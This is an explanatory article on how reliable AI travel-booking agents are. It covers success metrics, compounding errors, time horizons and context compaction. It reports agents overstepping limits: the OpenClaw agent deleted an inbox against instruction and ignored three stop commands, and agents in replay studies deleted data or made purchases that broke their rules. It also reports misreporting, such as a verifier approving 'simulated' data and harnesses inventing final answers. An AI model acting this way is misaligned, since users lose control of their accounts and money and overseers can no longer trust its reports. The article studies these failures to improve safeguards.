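Pass^k, a measure associated with tau-bench, is the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k attempts. An average score does not show whether an agent would succeed at the same task every time. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then pass^k = p^k, so an agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt has a 43% chance (0.9^8) of succeeding in all of eight attempts. The chance of completing a long task falls in the same way with each added step that could fail.

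To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. They calculate the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes, which is C(c, k) / C(n, k), and average it over the tasks. If an agent succeeds in six of eight runs, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 54%.

A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It rises with more attempts, while pass^k falls or stays the same. Pass@k suits work such as programming, where someone can test several versions and discard the bad ones. It is much less useful for bookings, because a failed attempt may already have bought the wrong ticket.

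Real attempts are not independent, mainly because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and always fails at the tenth, perhaps because it misreads one railway's timetable the same way every time. Its average success rate and its pass^8 are both 90%. A second agent that always succeeds at half of the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time at the rest also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is 58%. The first agent is easier to use, since people can learn which trips to book themselves.

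*τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents three times on each of 580 tasks in ten subject areas, including airlines and travel. The simulated customers are frustrated, anxious, disappointed or pleased, and can end the conversation if the agent wastes their time. With GLM-5.2 playing the customer, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 78.6% of attempts. It succeeded in all three attempts on 66.5% of tasks (its pass^3 score), compared with the 48.6% expected if each attempt had an independent 78.6% chance of success. Its failures were therefore partly concentrated in particular tasks, though it still succeeded on one attempt and failed on another in a good number of tasks.

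The next table uses Qwen3-235B as the customer instead. It gives pass^3, the share of tasks in which the model succeeded all three times.

| Model | Airline tasks | Travel tasks | All ten subject areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 32.9% | 30.0% | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 38.6% | 14.0% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 32.9% | 16.0% | 27.3% |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 30.0% | 12.0% | 26.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 30.0% | 6.0% | 24.7% |
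| MiniMax-M3 | 7.1% | 12.0% | 17.6% |

An agent's average score can stay steady even when the agent is unreliable in this way. Qin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4 through their whole benchmark five times, and its rate of reaching the top 5% stayed between 31.9% and 35.0%. The benchmark's average is therefore trustworthy, but the agent could still have succeeded at different trips in each run.

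### What the tests leave out

Prices don't change during most of these tests. COMPASS uses a stored set of offers for August 2025, and in AGIBenchmark nothing changes while the agent thinks. The live-search test by Choi and colleagues is an exception, but it grades plans, so a price change at checkout would not affect the score.

None of the five recent benchmarks includes a real payment page. The agents call tools with named fields, as they would over a direct connection to a seller, so they don't encounter pop-ups, expired sessions or requests from a bank to confirm the purchase. An agent that does well in these tests could therefore still fail at a real checkout. Qin and colleagues also acknowledge that real websites return much messier information than their tools do.

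Simulated users tend to answer promptly and to the point, while real users forget what they said, reply two days later or answer a different question. In TRIP-Bench, a manual check of 104 messages found that the simulated user followed its instructions 98% of the time, which makes the test fair but the user more orderly than a real traveller. Simulated users also make mistakes. In COMPASS, reviewers checked 198 of the simulated user's replies and found invented facts in about 12 of them (6.1%). An agent could fail a task by believing one.

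The choice of simulated user can affect an agent's score more than the choice of agent. GLM-5.3's pass^3 was 66.5% when GLM-5.2 played the customer and 31.7% when Qwen3-235B did. The higher score may be partly because the agent and the customer were closely related models, but Singh and colleagues cannot tell from these results which customer behaves more like a real person. Neither figure measures the chance that a real booking will succeed.

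The tasks and graders can be wrong as well. Singh and colleagues corrected 101 of their 580 tasks after reviewing them by hand. Without that review, the benchmark would have counted some good answers as failures. Zhu and colleagues wrote a second grader to check the first. The two agreed on every goal, but the original grader had wrongly passed three reports. The software around a model can also distort its score. Nemotron 3 Nano scored zero largely because of a format mismatch. In 60 of its 72 runs, it ended with a tool call that the server did not recognise.

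Some features of the tests make agents look worse than they might in practice. Researchers fill the tasks with traps, such as the eight-minute connection, that many ordinary trips don't have. Qi and colleagues also limited each agent to 15 calls. A commercial product can search for longer, check the total in its own code and show the user the basket before paying.

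## How small error rates grow over a long chain of steps

The holiday in Vienna, Budapest and Prague takes about five times as many steps as AGIBenchmark's conference trip. A simple formula gives a first estimate of how much harder the longer job is.

Let e be the per-step error rate, the chance that a given step introduces a mistake that nobody later corrects. Suppose that e is the same for every step and that a mistake on one step doesn't change the odds on the next. The agent then gets the first step right with probability 1 − e, the first two with probability (1 − e)^2, and all n steps with probability

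P = (1 − e)^n

| Per-step error rate | One flight (12 steps) | The holiday (60 steps) | The same holiday with wasted steps (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 54% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 89% | 55% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 98.8% | 94% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.0% |

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right therefore completes the holiday task correctly only a little more than half the time. To succeed in 95% of runs, it needs an error rate below about 0.09%, or one uncorrected mistake in roughly 1,170 steps. To succeed in 99% of runs, it can make only one uncorrected mistake in about 6,000 steps.

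The formula also gives the number of steps an agent can take before its chance of success falls to s, which is n = ln(s) / ln(1 − e). With an error rate of 1%, the chance falls to 50% after 69 steps. With 0.1%, it takes 693. The second agent can therefore do a job ten times as long with the same chance of success, even though a test of single steps would show only a small improvement, from 99% to 99.9%. Sinha and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*.

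An agent's success rate on short tasks gives a rough estimate of its success rate on long ones. If an agent books single flights correctly 90% of the time, its estimated chance of completing five jobs of that size correctly is 59% (0.9^5). Splitting a holiday booking into five short jobs does not by itself improve the odds, because the user still needs all five to be right.

### Measuring length in hours

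One agent may need 40 steps to book a holiday that another books in 100. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, instead measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR's fitted curve gives it an even chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

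Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of this human time. Its chance of success then halves with every further T:

P = 0.5^(t/T)

Here t is the time a person needs and T is the agent's 50% horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. This is the same formula as before in different units. If a person would need three hours to book the 60-step holiday, an agent with a ten-hour horizon would succeed 81% of the time, or make an error on 0.35% of steps. By the same formula, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

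The horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. For a success rate p, it is T × ln(p) / ln(0.5), where T is the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an 80% horizon of about 3 hours 13 minutes, a 90% horizon of about an hour and a half, and a 99% horizon of about nine minutes. Few people could compare flights, choose one and pay for it in nine minutes, so this agent might not get even a single booking right 99 times out of 100.

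### METR's latest measurements

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported in March that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the number literally, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because METR had few tasks that long and had often guessed how much time a person would need for them. Until recently, METR's page described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

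METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The new set of tasks includes much longer and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. If that means a 50% success rate on 40-hour tasks, Ord's formula gives a 99% success rate only on tasks of 35 minutes or less.

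At that pace, in about 22 months agents would succeed 99% of the time on tasks they complete half the time today. Ord's formula puts the 99% horizon at about 1/70 of the 50% horizon, a difference of a little over six doublings. In 2025, when the doubling time looked more like seven months, Ord estimated the wait at about four years.

These horizons mostly come from tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR found similar growth in other fields but very different horizons, and it has not published a horizon for travel. A booking agent's horizon could be longer than its software horizon because filling in a form is easier than debugging, or shorter because travel sites change while the agent works and it gets only one try at a payment.

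Real work may generally be harder for AI than the tasks METR tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google have released about their internal research work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated METR-style horizons for these models from a separate capability index, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but they are probably too large to be explained by estimation error alone.

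The human completion times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. An agent with a stated horizon of ten hours might have an actual horizon of four hours or 23 hours. The doubling time hardly changed in any version of this analysis.

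### Does an agent become safer as a task goes on?

Under Ord's constant failure rate, the 50% horizon should be about three times the 80% one. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found a bigger gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter. Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve from survival analysis, called a Weibull curve, to METR's data:

P = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

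The scale λ sets how long tasks can be before failure becomes likely, and the shape κ sets whether the failure rate changes during a task. A κ of 1 gives Ord's constant rate, and a κ below 1 means the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and a value of 0.37 for people. These findings convinced Ord, who withdrew the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026.

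If two agents have the same 50% horizon, the one whose failure rate falls more over the course of a task does better on very long tasks but worse on short ones, because more of its failures come early. At high reliability, the newer curve therefore predicts that an agent can handle only shorter tasks than the old curve suggested. The table compares three curves for an agent with a ten-hour 50% horizon. The middle row uses the formula from METR (2026), with the slope that makes the 80% horizon a fifth of the 50% horizon.

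| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 3 hours 13 minutes | 9 minutes |
| METR's logistic curve | 2 hours | 3 minutes |
| Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 | 1 hour 31 minutes | 31 seconds |

Hamilton found that the Weibull and logistic curves fit the data about equally well, so there is little basis for choosing between a 99% horizon of three minutes and one of 31 seconds. Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish one, because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the answer. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. Companies that sell booking agents handle far more bookings than that, so they could probably measure the 99% level directly.

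κ is also an unreliable guide to what happens inside a run, because the failure rate across many runs can fall over time even when the rate within each run stays constant. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of 20 hours. In the first hour, 27% of runs fail. Of the runs that survive five hours, only 5% fail in the sixth, because almost all the surviving runs are on easy tasks.

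Zhao (2026) proves a general version of this in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. In a model where tasks differ in difficulty, a fitted κ of 0.6 implies only that the true shape parameter within a task is at least 0.6. The same curve could come from a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises during a run. Hamilton's result is therefore weak evidence that an agent halfway through a holiday booking is less likely to fail than it was at the start.

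Zhao also tested whether the early steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, Zhao doubled the number of steps and compared accuracy on the early steps that both versions shared. Accuracy was lower in the longer version every time. The longer task came with longer lists, which seemed to be the largest cause of the drop, even though they added only 144 tokens of input for the first model. If booking agents behave the same way, an agent asked to make six purchases may handle the flight search slightly worse than one that only has to find a flight. The 59% estimate for five flight-sized jobs would then be too high.

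### A sudden drop instead of a smooth decline

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, studied the effect of length by making the same tasks longer. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They measure a task's length by the smallest number of useful actions that would complete it. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 counts as eight actions. They lengthened the operating-system and database tasks by inserting extra steps that the agent could not skip, and the web and robot tasks by joining several tasks into one.

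The published curves cover GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, with three runs at each task length. As tasks were lengthened, success rates held steady or fell slightly at first, then dropped sharply to near zero. The sharp drop came after very few extensions on web and robot tasks, and after more on operating system and database tasks. Except on robot tasks, the gap between the models narrowed once both success rates were falling sharply, so the model that did better on short tasks had little advantage on long ones.

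If the error rate were constant, the compounding formula implies that an agent that completes one task 80% of the time should complete two 64% of the time and four 41% of the time, with the largest losses at the beginning. A plateau followed by a cliff suggests instead that the error rate rises with length. This fits Zhao's experiments and doesn't contradict Hamilton, since a rising rate may not be visible in METR's curve. Part of the cliff may come from how HORIZON measures length, though. It counts levels of extension, and if one level adds more steps than another, a smooth decline per step can look abrupt.

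Both models date from 2025, and current ones would presumably handle longer tasks before their success rate drops sharply. For someone using an agent, the suddenness of the drop matters more than the task length at which it happens. If an agent has booked two-city trips without trouble, the formula predicts that a four-city trip will be somewhat riskier, but HORIZON suggests it could fail almost every time.

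### Corrected mistakes and repeated ones

Agents catch some of their own mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake on a share r of its steps and later corrects a share c of those mistakes, the error rate that remains is e = r × (1 − c). With mistakes on 1% of steps and nine in ten of them corrected, e falls to 0.1%, which raises the chance of booking the whole holiday correctly from 55% to 94%. Making the model ten times more accurate would have the same effect, but adding a good check is often easier. A correction counts in full only if the agent makes it before the payment.

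When METR's researchers read failed runs for their 2025 paper, they found that newer models adapted to their mistakes much more often than GPT-4, which tended to repeat the action that had failed.

Mistakes that stay in the record can also cause new ones. Sinha and colleagues tested whether models could keep going on a long task with very easy steps. At every turn, the model looked up the numbers for some words in a list it had been given and added them to a running total. Models that were almost perfect on the first turn still got worse over many turns. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models still had the problem, but models that reasoned at length before answering largely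 avoided it. Most of today's agents reason this way, so the problem may be less serious for them.

Self-conditioning raises the error rate after an agent's first mistake, so it does not change the chance of a run with no mistakes. Suppose the error rate is 1% until a mistake occurs and 5% from then on. An agent that makes its first mistake at step 10 of the holiday would make an average of 2.5 more in the remaining 50 steps, compared with 0.5 at the original rate. Fewer runs then end with a single mistake, and more end with several. Corrected mistakes are also more harmful than they seem, because the wrong date stays in the record after the agent fixes it.

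Agents also do worse when the record is merely long. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes a study of web agents that succeeded on 40–50% of short tasks but on fewer than 10% of the same tasks when these were placed inside a longer history. The information they needed was still in the model's input, but they failed mostly because they lost track of the goal or kept repeating the same steps.

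In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) call the missing quality coherence, meaning that an agent's actions stay consistent with a single, developing picture of the goal and the plan. The formula doesn't account for coherence because it treats each step as independent. They list as an open problem whether any general theory can predict long-run reliability, so the formula is best used as a first estimate, followed by testing the agent on tasks as long as those it will be given.

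### Steps and tasks of unequal difficulty

Some steps are much harder than others, but for a given average error rate, this hardly affects the chance of a correct run. If step i has error rate e_i, that chance is the product of all the terms (1 − e_i). Suppose 54 of the holiday's steps have an error rate of 0.1% and the other six have one of 9.1%. The average is still 1%, and the chance of a correct run is 53%, compared with 55% if every step had the same error rate. The differences between steps do matter a great deal when deciding which steps to fix.

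Differences between whole tasks have a larger effect, in the opposite direction. If an agent never makes a mistake on half of all holidays and has a 2% error rate on the rest, its average is again 1%, but it gets 65% of holidays right. The same pattern made the pass^3 scores in τ-Emotion-Bench higher than independent attempts would have produced.

METR's data shows the same pattern. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. Its results varied from run to run only on the remaining third. Zhao cites an analysis in which 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. A 50% horizon is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent will manage to book a particular trip. Someone who books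 the same route every month would learn much more from a few trial runs.

Length is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. A simple booking probably takes two to 30 minutes, and booking a three-city holiday probably takes longer, so success with simple bookings would be a poor guide to success with three-city holidays.

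### Voting, and a puzzle with a million steps

If one answer is unreliable, an agent can ask for several and take the most common. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. At an error rate of 0.2% per move, a single model would have practically no chance of finishing.

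They gave each move to a fresh call of the model, which saw the current position and the strategy but not the long record of earlier moves. This also removed any self-conditioning. The system threw away answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were more likely to be wrong, and kept asking until one move was ahead of every other by a set number of votes, k. When there are only two candidate answers and the model picks the right one with probability p, the right one wins the vote with probability

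p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

When p is 99.8%, requiring a three-vote lead cuts the error rate per move from one in 500 to about eight in a billion. The chance of getting every move right is then about 99%, and the system did complete the puzzle without an error. The cost also grows slowly, because each vote added to the required lead divides the error rate by about 500.

The calculation assumes that the model is right more often than wrong at every step, and that its mistakes differ from one sample to the next. The second condition can easily fail on a travel site. If a page shows the date 12 May as 05/12, the model may read it as 5 December in every sample, and the wrong date will then win the vote. If the model is more likely to give the wrong answer than the right one at one step in 1,000, extra votes will not remove those errors, and the chance of booking a 60-step holiday correctly cannot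 rise above about 94%. Adding a different model might help, as might a connection to the seller that returns dates in a fixed format.

Towers of Hanoi also has exactly one best move in each position, and the researchers supplied the strategy. Travel choices are more open, so five samples might pick five different acceptable hotels in Budapest, and the vote would have no winner. Voting suits narrow questions better, such as whether the basket matches the request.

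Payments also limit the use of repeated sampling. An agent can sample its decision to pay as often as it likes, but the harness must carry out only one payment, because three attempts at buying the flights could leave the user with three sets of tickets. Repeating the whole task and keeping the best run may not work well even for plans that involve no spending. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a test of ten leading agents in which extra attempts did not reliably help, partly because the agents could not identify which attempt had succeeded.

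Voting on every step of the holiday until one answer leads by three votes would take at least 180 calls to the model, compared with at least 18 for voting only on the six committing actions.

### What the mistakes cost

A chance of success treats a wrong museum ticket and a wrong flight as equally bad. Expected loss, the average amount of money a user loses per run, weights each mistake by its cost:

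L = p_1 × c_1 + p_2 × c_2 + … + p_m × c_m

The sum runs over the m committing actions. For each one, p is the chance that the agent gets it wrong and c is the money the user cannot get back. A search mistake that leads to a wrong purchase counts towards the p of that purchase. For the holiday, the table sets every p at 1% and assumes that someone notices a wrong hotel in Vienna or Prague in time to cancel it for free. For comparison, it also gives the other 54 steps a 1% error rate and includes five cents in wasted computing costs for each mistake that never reaches a payment.

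| Action | Lost if wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | €640 | €6.40 |
| Hotel in Budapest | €390 | €3.90 |
| Trains | €180 | €1.80 |
| Museum tickets | €96 | €0.96 |
| Hotels in Vienna and Prague | €0 | €0.00 |
| The other 54 steps together | €0.05 each | €0.03 |
| Total | | €13.09 |

The six committing actions are a tenth of the steps and account for 99.8% of the loss. If nobody notices a wrong hotel in Vienna or Prague until it is too late, those two bookings add €8.70 to the loss and raise that share further. A check that stopped nine out of ten wrong purchases would cut the loss from the committing actions from €13.06 to €1.31, even if the agent kept making as many mistakes in its searches.

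A mistake can cost more than the price of the item. A wrong flight date can cost €1,306 rather than the €640 price of the flights, because it can also make the other three non-refundable purchases useless. If we count the full €1,306, the flights account for €13.06 of the €19.72 expected loss, or about two thirds. For a user who is willing to check only one purchase, the most useful check is therefore of the flights, before the agent buys anything else. The expected loss from the flights would be even larger if new tickets cost more than the originals.

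Unlike the compounding formula, the expected-loss formula does not assume that errors are independent, because averages add up the same way whether mistakes happen separately or together. If the four non-refundable purchases go wrong independently, the user has roughly a 4% chance of losing something, usually one item. If they always go wrong together, the user has a 1% chance of losing all €1,306. Many people would find the second case much harder to accept, but the expected loss is €13.06 in both.

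Success rate and expected loss can rank two agents in opposite orders. Suppose a cautious agent has a 0.1% error rate on the six committing actions and a 1% error rate on the 54 other steps, where its mistakes make it give up before paying. It completes 58% of holidays correctly and loses at most €1.31 on average. A second agent has a 2% error rate on the committing actions and a 0.1% error rate on the other steps. It completes 84% correctly and loses €26.12 on average. A benchmark that reports only completed holidays would rank the second agent far higher, although its mistakes cost users about 20 times as much.

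## How an early mistake or a forgotten instruction reaches the payment

The compounding formula counts an agent's mistakes but does not show how one of them costs money. Suppose the user asks for three nights each in Vienna, Budapest and Prague, starting on 12 May, so the travellers should reach Budapest on 15 May. At step 8, while writing its plan, the model counts 12, 13 and 14 May as the three days in Vienna and puts the arrival in Budapest on 14 May.

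| Step | What the agent does | What it checks against |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Notes 14 May as the arrival date in Budapest | Nothing |
| 31 | Searches for hotels in Budapest for 14–17 May | Its plan |
| 36 | Compares the results and picks a hotel for €390 | The dates it searched for |
| 40 | Reads the Vienna hotel's confirmation, with check-out on 15 May | The guests' names and the price |
| 44 | Asks for a fresh quote for 14–17 May | The price it found earlier |
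| 45 | Pays €390, non-refundable | The quote |
| 46 | Reads the confirmation for 14–17 May | The payment |

Every step after step 8 looks correct. The hotel has a room on the dates the agent asked for, the price hasn't changed, and the trip is still under €2,400. But the travellers have paid for a room in Budapest on a night they will spend in Vienna, and they have no room for their last night in Budapest. The hotel may also give their room away when nobody turns up on the 14th.

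The agent had 36 steps in which to notice the mistake before the payment, but most of them gave it no chance to, because it was comparing the wrong date with another copy of the same date. The exception was step 40, when the Vienna confirmation showed that the travellers had a hotel there on the night of 14 May. If each of the 36 steps had offered a 5% chance of noticing, the mistake would have reached the payment only 16% of the time.

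*LongRCA Bench* (2026) describes a similar mistake in a 223-step simulated run, in which several agents planned a three-day trip to Fort Lauderdale for at most $1,200. At step 73, the accommodation agent mistook $317, the hotel's price for one night, for the price of two nights. A verifying agent approved the budget and later rechecked the hotel without flagging that figure. The managing agent corrected a different sum, from $357 to $257, but left the hotel at $317. Flights cost $596 and the hotel actually cost $634, so these two items alone exceeded the limit by $30.

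An early mistake can also show up later as a different problem. In a simulated airline case from *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), the agent changed a customer's flights successfully, then committed at step 25 to a plan to upgrade part of the trip. Several payments then failed, and the agent handed the customer over to a person at the end of the 49-step run. Anyone who read only the last few steps would blame the payments rather than the plan made at step 25.

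Agents are much better at noticing error messages than wrong data. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models through 24 tasks, some involving travel bookings, and made one tool malfunction partway through. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91% of trials when the tool returned an error message, but in only 59% when it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number 20–60% too high or too low. They also reported a problem in 27% of trials in which nothing was wrong, so they probably flagged some of the wrong values by chance. Telling one pair of models to check every result made no difference. The models were small or fairly old, and newer ones may do better.

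### Tracing 95 failed runs back to the first mistake

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues looked for where each of 95 failed runs first went wrong. The runs came from two public collections of failures by teams of agents. In 88 of them, the agents had to answer a question, often by searching the web. The other seven came from a collection that includes programming tasks. The study therefore covers no real bookings or payments.

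After excluding seven very long runs, the researchers began with 20 runs of varied length and worked through further batches until their budget ran out. Most of the question-answering runs were much shorter than a 60-step holiday booking. The median was nine steps for one system and 33 for the other.

Anthropic's AI model Claude annotated the runs. A separate instance read each run in full and filled in 38 fields under written rules, citing a specific step for each event it reported. Software checked the format of the answers. The researchers also compared Claude's findings with existing human labels for the 88 question-answering runs. These labels mark the step that needed correcting to prevent the failure. Claude picked the same step in 40 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. The earlier picks may not be disagreements, because Claude was looking for where the mistake began.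 No person has annotated any of the runs under the same rules, so the percentages are approximate.

In the question-answering runs, the first mistake came at a median of 18% of the way through, which would be about step 11 of the holiday booking. The failure became visible after a further 67% of the run. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the first mistakes were bad decisions made with adequate information, 26% were invented facts, and 11% came from misreading or ignoring something in the input. The failure appeared a median of 8.5 steps after an agent misread information, compared with five steps after it invented a fact.

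In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence of the mistake before the run failed. The Vienna confirmation at step 40 would be evidence of this kind. In 60 of those 68 runs (88%), agents had the evidence and did not act on it. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

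An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents responded in 34, usually by trying again or changing the plan. Four of these responses removed part of the error, but none removed all of it. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief behind it. If the first hotel in Budapest had been full on 14 May, such an agent would have looked for another hotel for the same date.

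The zero results partly from how the researchers chose the runs. If an agent had fully corrected its mistake, the run would probably have succeeded and never entered a collection of failures. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and Parmar (2026) partly avoid this problem by including successful runs among their 2,518. They found that agents rarely catch their own first mistake, and that agents had deleted data in some runs that counted as solved.

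The harness can also hide how a run failed. Wang and colleagues searched the text of 58 runs by one system and found that a content filter had stopped 26 of them. In 25 of these, the harness then produced a final answer that no agent had written. A booking harness with the same fault could report a hotel reservation that no agent had made.

### Context compaction

An agent can also start with the right instruction and lose it. Search results and web pages quickly fill the model's limited input. When the record of a run nears the limit, the harness usually has the model summarise the work so far, discards the full record and continues from the summary. This is called context compaction. The agent then loses anything the summary omits, unless the harness has stored it elsewhere.

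Suppose the user told the agent to ask before buying anything non-refundable. After the agent has booked the flights and the Vienna hotel, the harness compacts the record. The summary contains the route, the €2,400 limit, the bookings so far and the next job, which is to find a hotel in Budapest, but it omits the rule about asking. The agent can still continue the task from this summary. It buys the €390 room without asking, and nothing in its input indicates that it should have asked.

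Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, suspect that models writing these summaries favour whatever they need to continue the task. A model can finish a booking without the instruction to ask first, so the summary may omit it. In their main experiments, the models dropped many constraints that should have persisted, even though they were explicitly told to include them.

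Whether a holiday booking triggers compaction depends on the product. Some recent models can read about a million tokens at once, far more than most bookings need. But *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) cites reports that some developers compact after only 5,000 to 20,000 tokens, an amount a few long web pages could reach.

### Summer Yue's inbox

The best-known case happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, whose job is to make AI systems do what people intend. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director*, Yue's agent, OpenClaw, was already archiving old email from other accounts when Yue asked it to check one more inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Yue added, "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent began deleting emails.

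Screenshots described on the programmer Simon Willison's blog show Yue telling the agent three times to stop between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. while it kept issuing commands. Ahmed (2026) reported in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that Yue could not stop it by phone and had to run to the computer.

Yue had tried the same instruction on a small test inbox, where it worked well. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and Yue said the agent lost the instruction at that point. This is probably right but may not fully explain what happened. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying that some settings telling the agent to be proactive might have remained after an attempt to delete them all. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after three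 new messages telling it to stop.

A booking agent could pass a small trial for the same reason. Testing it on one restaurant table may never trigger compaction, so the user wouldn't learn whether the agent would still follow a rule while booking a three-city holiday.

### How often restrictions disappear

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replayed the inbox case 100 times with an open model, gpt-oss-120b. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary kept the restriction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 (8%), compared with 28 of the other 75 (37%). Repeating the restriction in the first message after compaction reduced the sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

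The same researchers also inserted 15 kinds of restriction into long records of chats, tool use and research. On average, the summaries kept only 17% of them. In one test, labelling restrictions as important raised the share kept from 9% to 22%. The share was usually higher when the user stated the restrictions shortly before compaction.

Salle and colleagues found that summaries did far better in 44 real programming sessions, keeping 81% of the users' requirements. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap, including the models used and the restrictions in the other study, which often had little to do with the surrounding text. Losses also varied by type of requirement, from 6% for what to build to 36% for how to work and 37% for what to leave alone. "Book a hotel in Budapest" resembles the first type, while "ask me before you pay" is an instruction about how to work.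 The loss rate for a payment rule like the second may be closer to one in three than one in five.

Rule losses accumulate over repeated compactions, because a later summary cannot restore a rule that an earlier one dropped. In a test with three rules against cheating, the summaries were missing an average of 0.9 rules after the first compaction and 1.9 after the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6's summaries lacked an average of 0.5 of the three rules, compared with 1.8 for GPT-5.4 and 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

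Chen tested whether agents still follow a rule after it may have disappeared from their record, using seven models and nine rules, including a ban on purchases above $100. No agent broke any rule while the full record was available. After the record was compacted into a summary, agents broke the rules in 30% of trials overall and in 43% of trials with the purchase limit. Chen used very short summaries, which probably made the problem worse. In a separate test, the rate was 7% with 300-word summaries and 28% with 15-word summaries.

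Whether an agent follows the rules can depend more on the model that writes the summary than on the one that makes the purchase. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of trials when it worked from its own summaries, but in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. A company that uses a cheap model for summaries could therefore make a booking agent that usually follows the rules much more likely to break them.

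### Four checks before the payment

For each failed run, Wang and colleagues also recorded which kinds of check could have reached the part of the system that contained the mistake and detected it. The table shows four that would help with wrong dates, wrong prices and lost restrictions.

| Check | Share of the 95 runs it could have reached | Runs in which it was the most direct check |
|---|---|---|
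| A separate model reads evidence the agent did not use | 74% | 11 |
| The harness stores the task's conditions at the start | 67% | 17 |
| The agent re-reads facts from their source before acting | 43% | 17 |
| The harness records where each fact came from | 38% | 20 |

The shares overlap because several checks could have helped in the same run. Claude judged which checks might have worked, but nobody has rerun the tasks with them in place, so the real success rates could be much lower.

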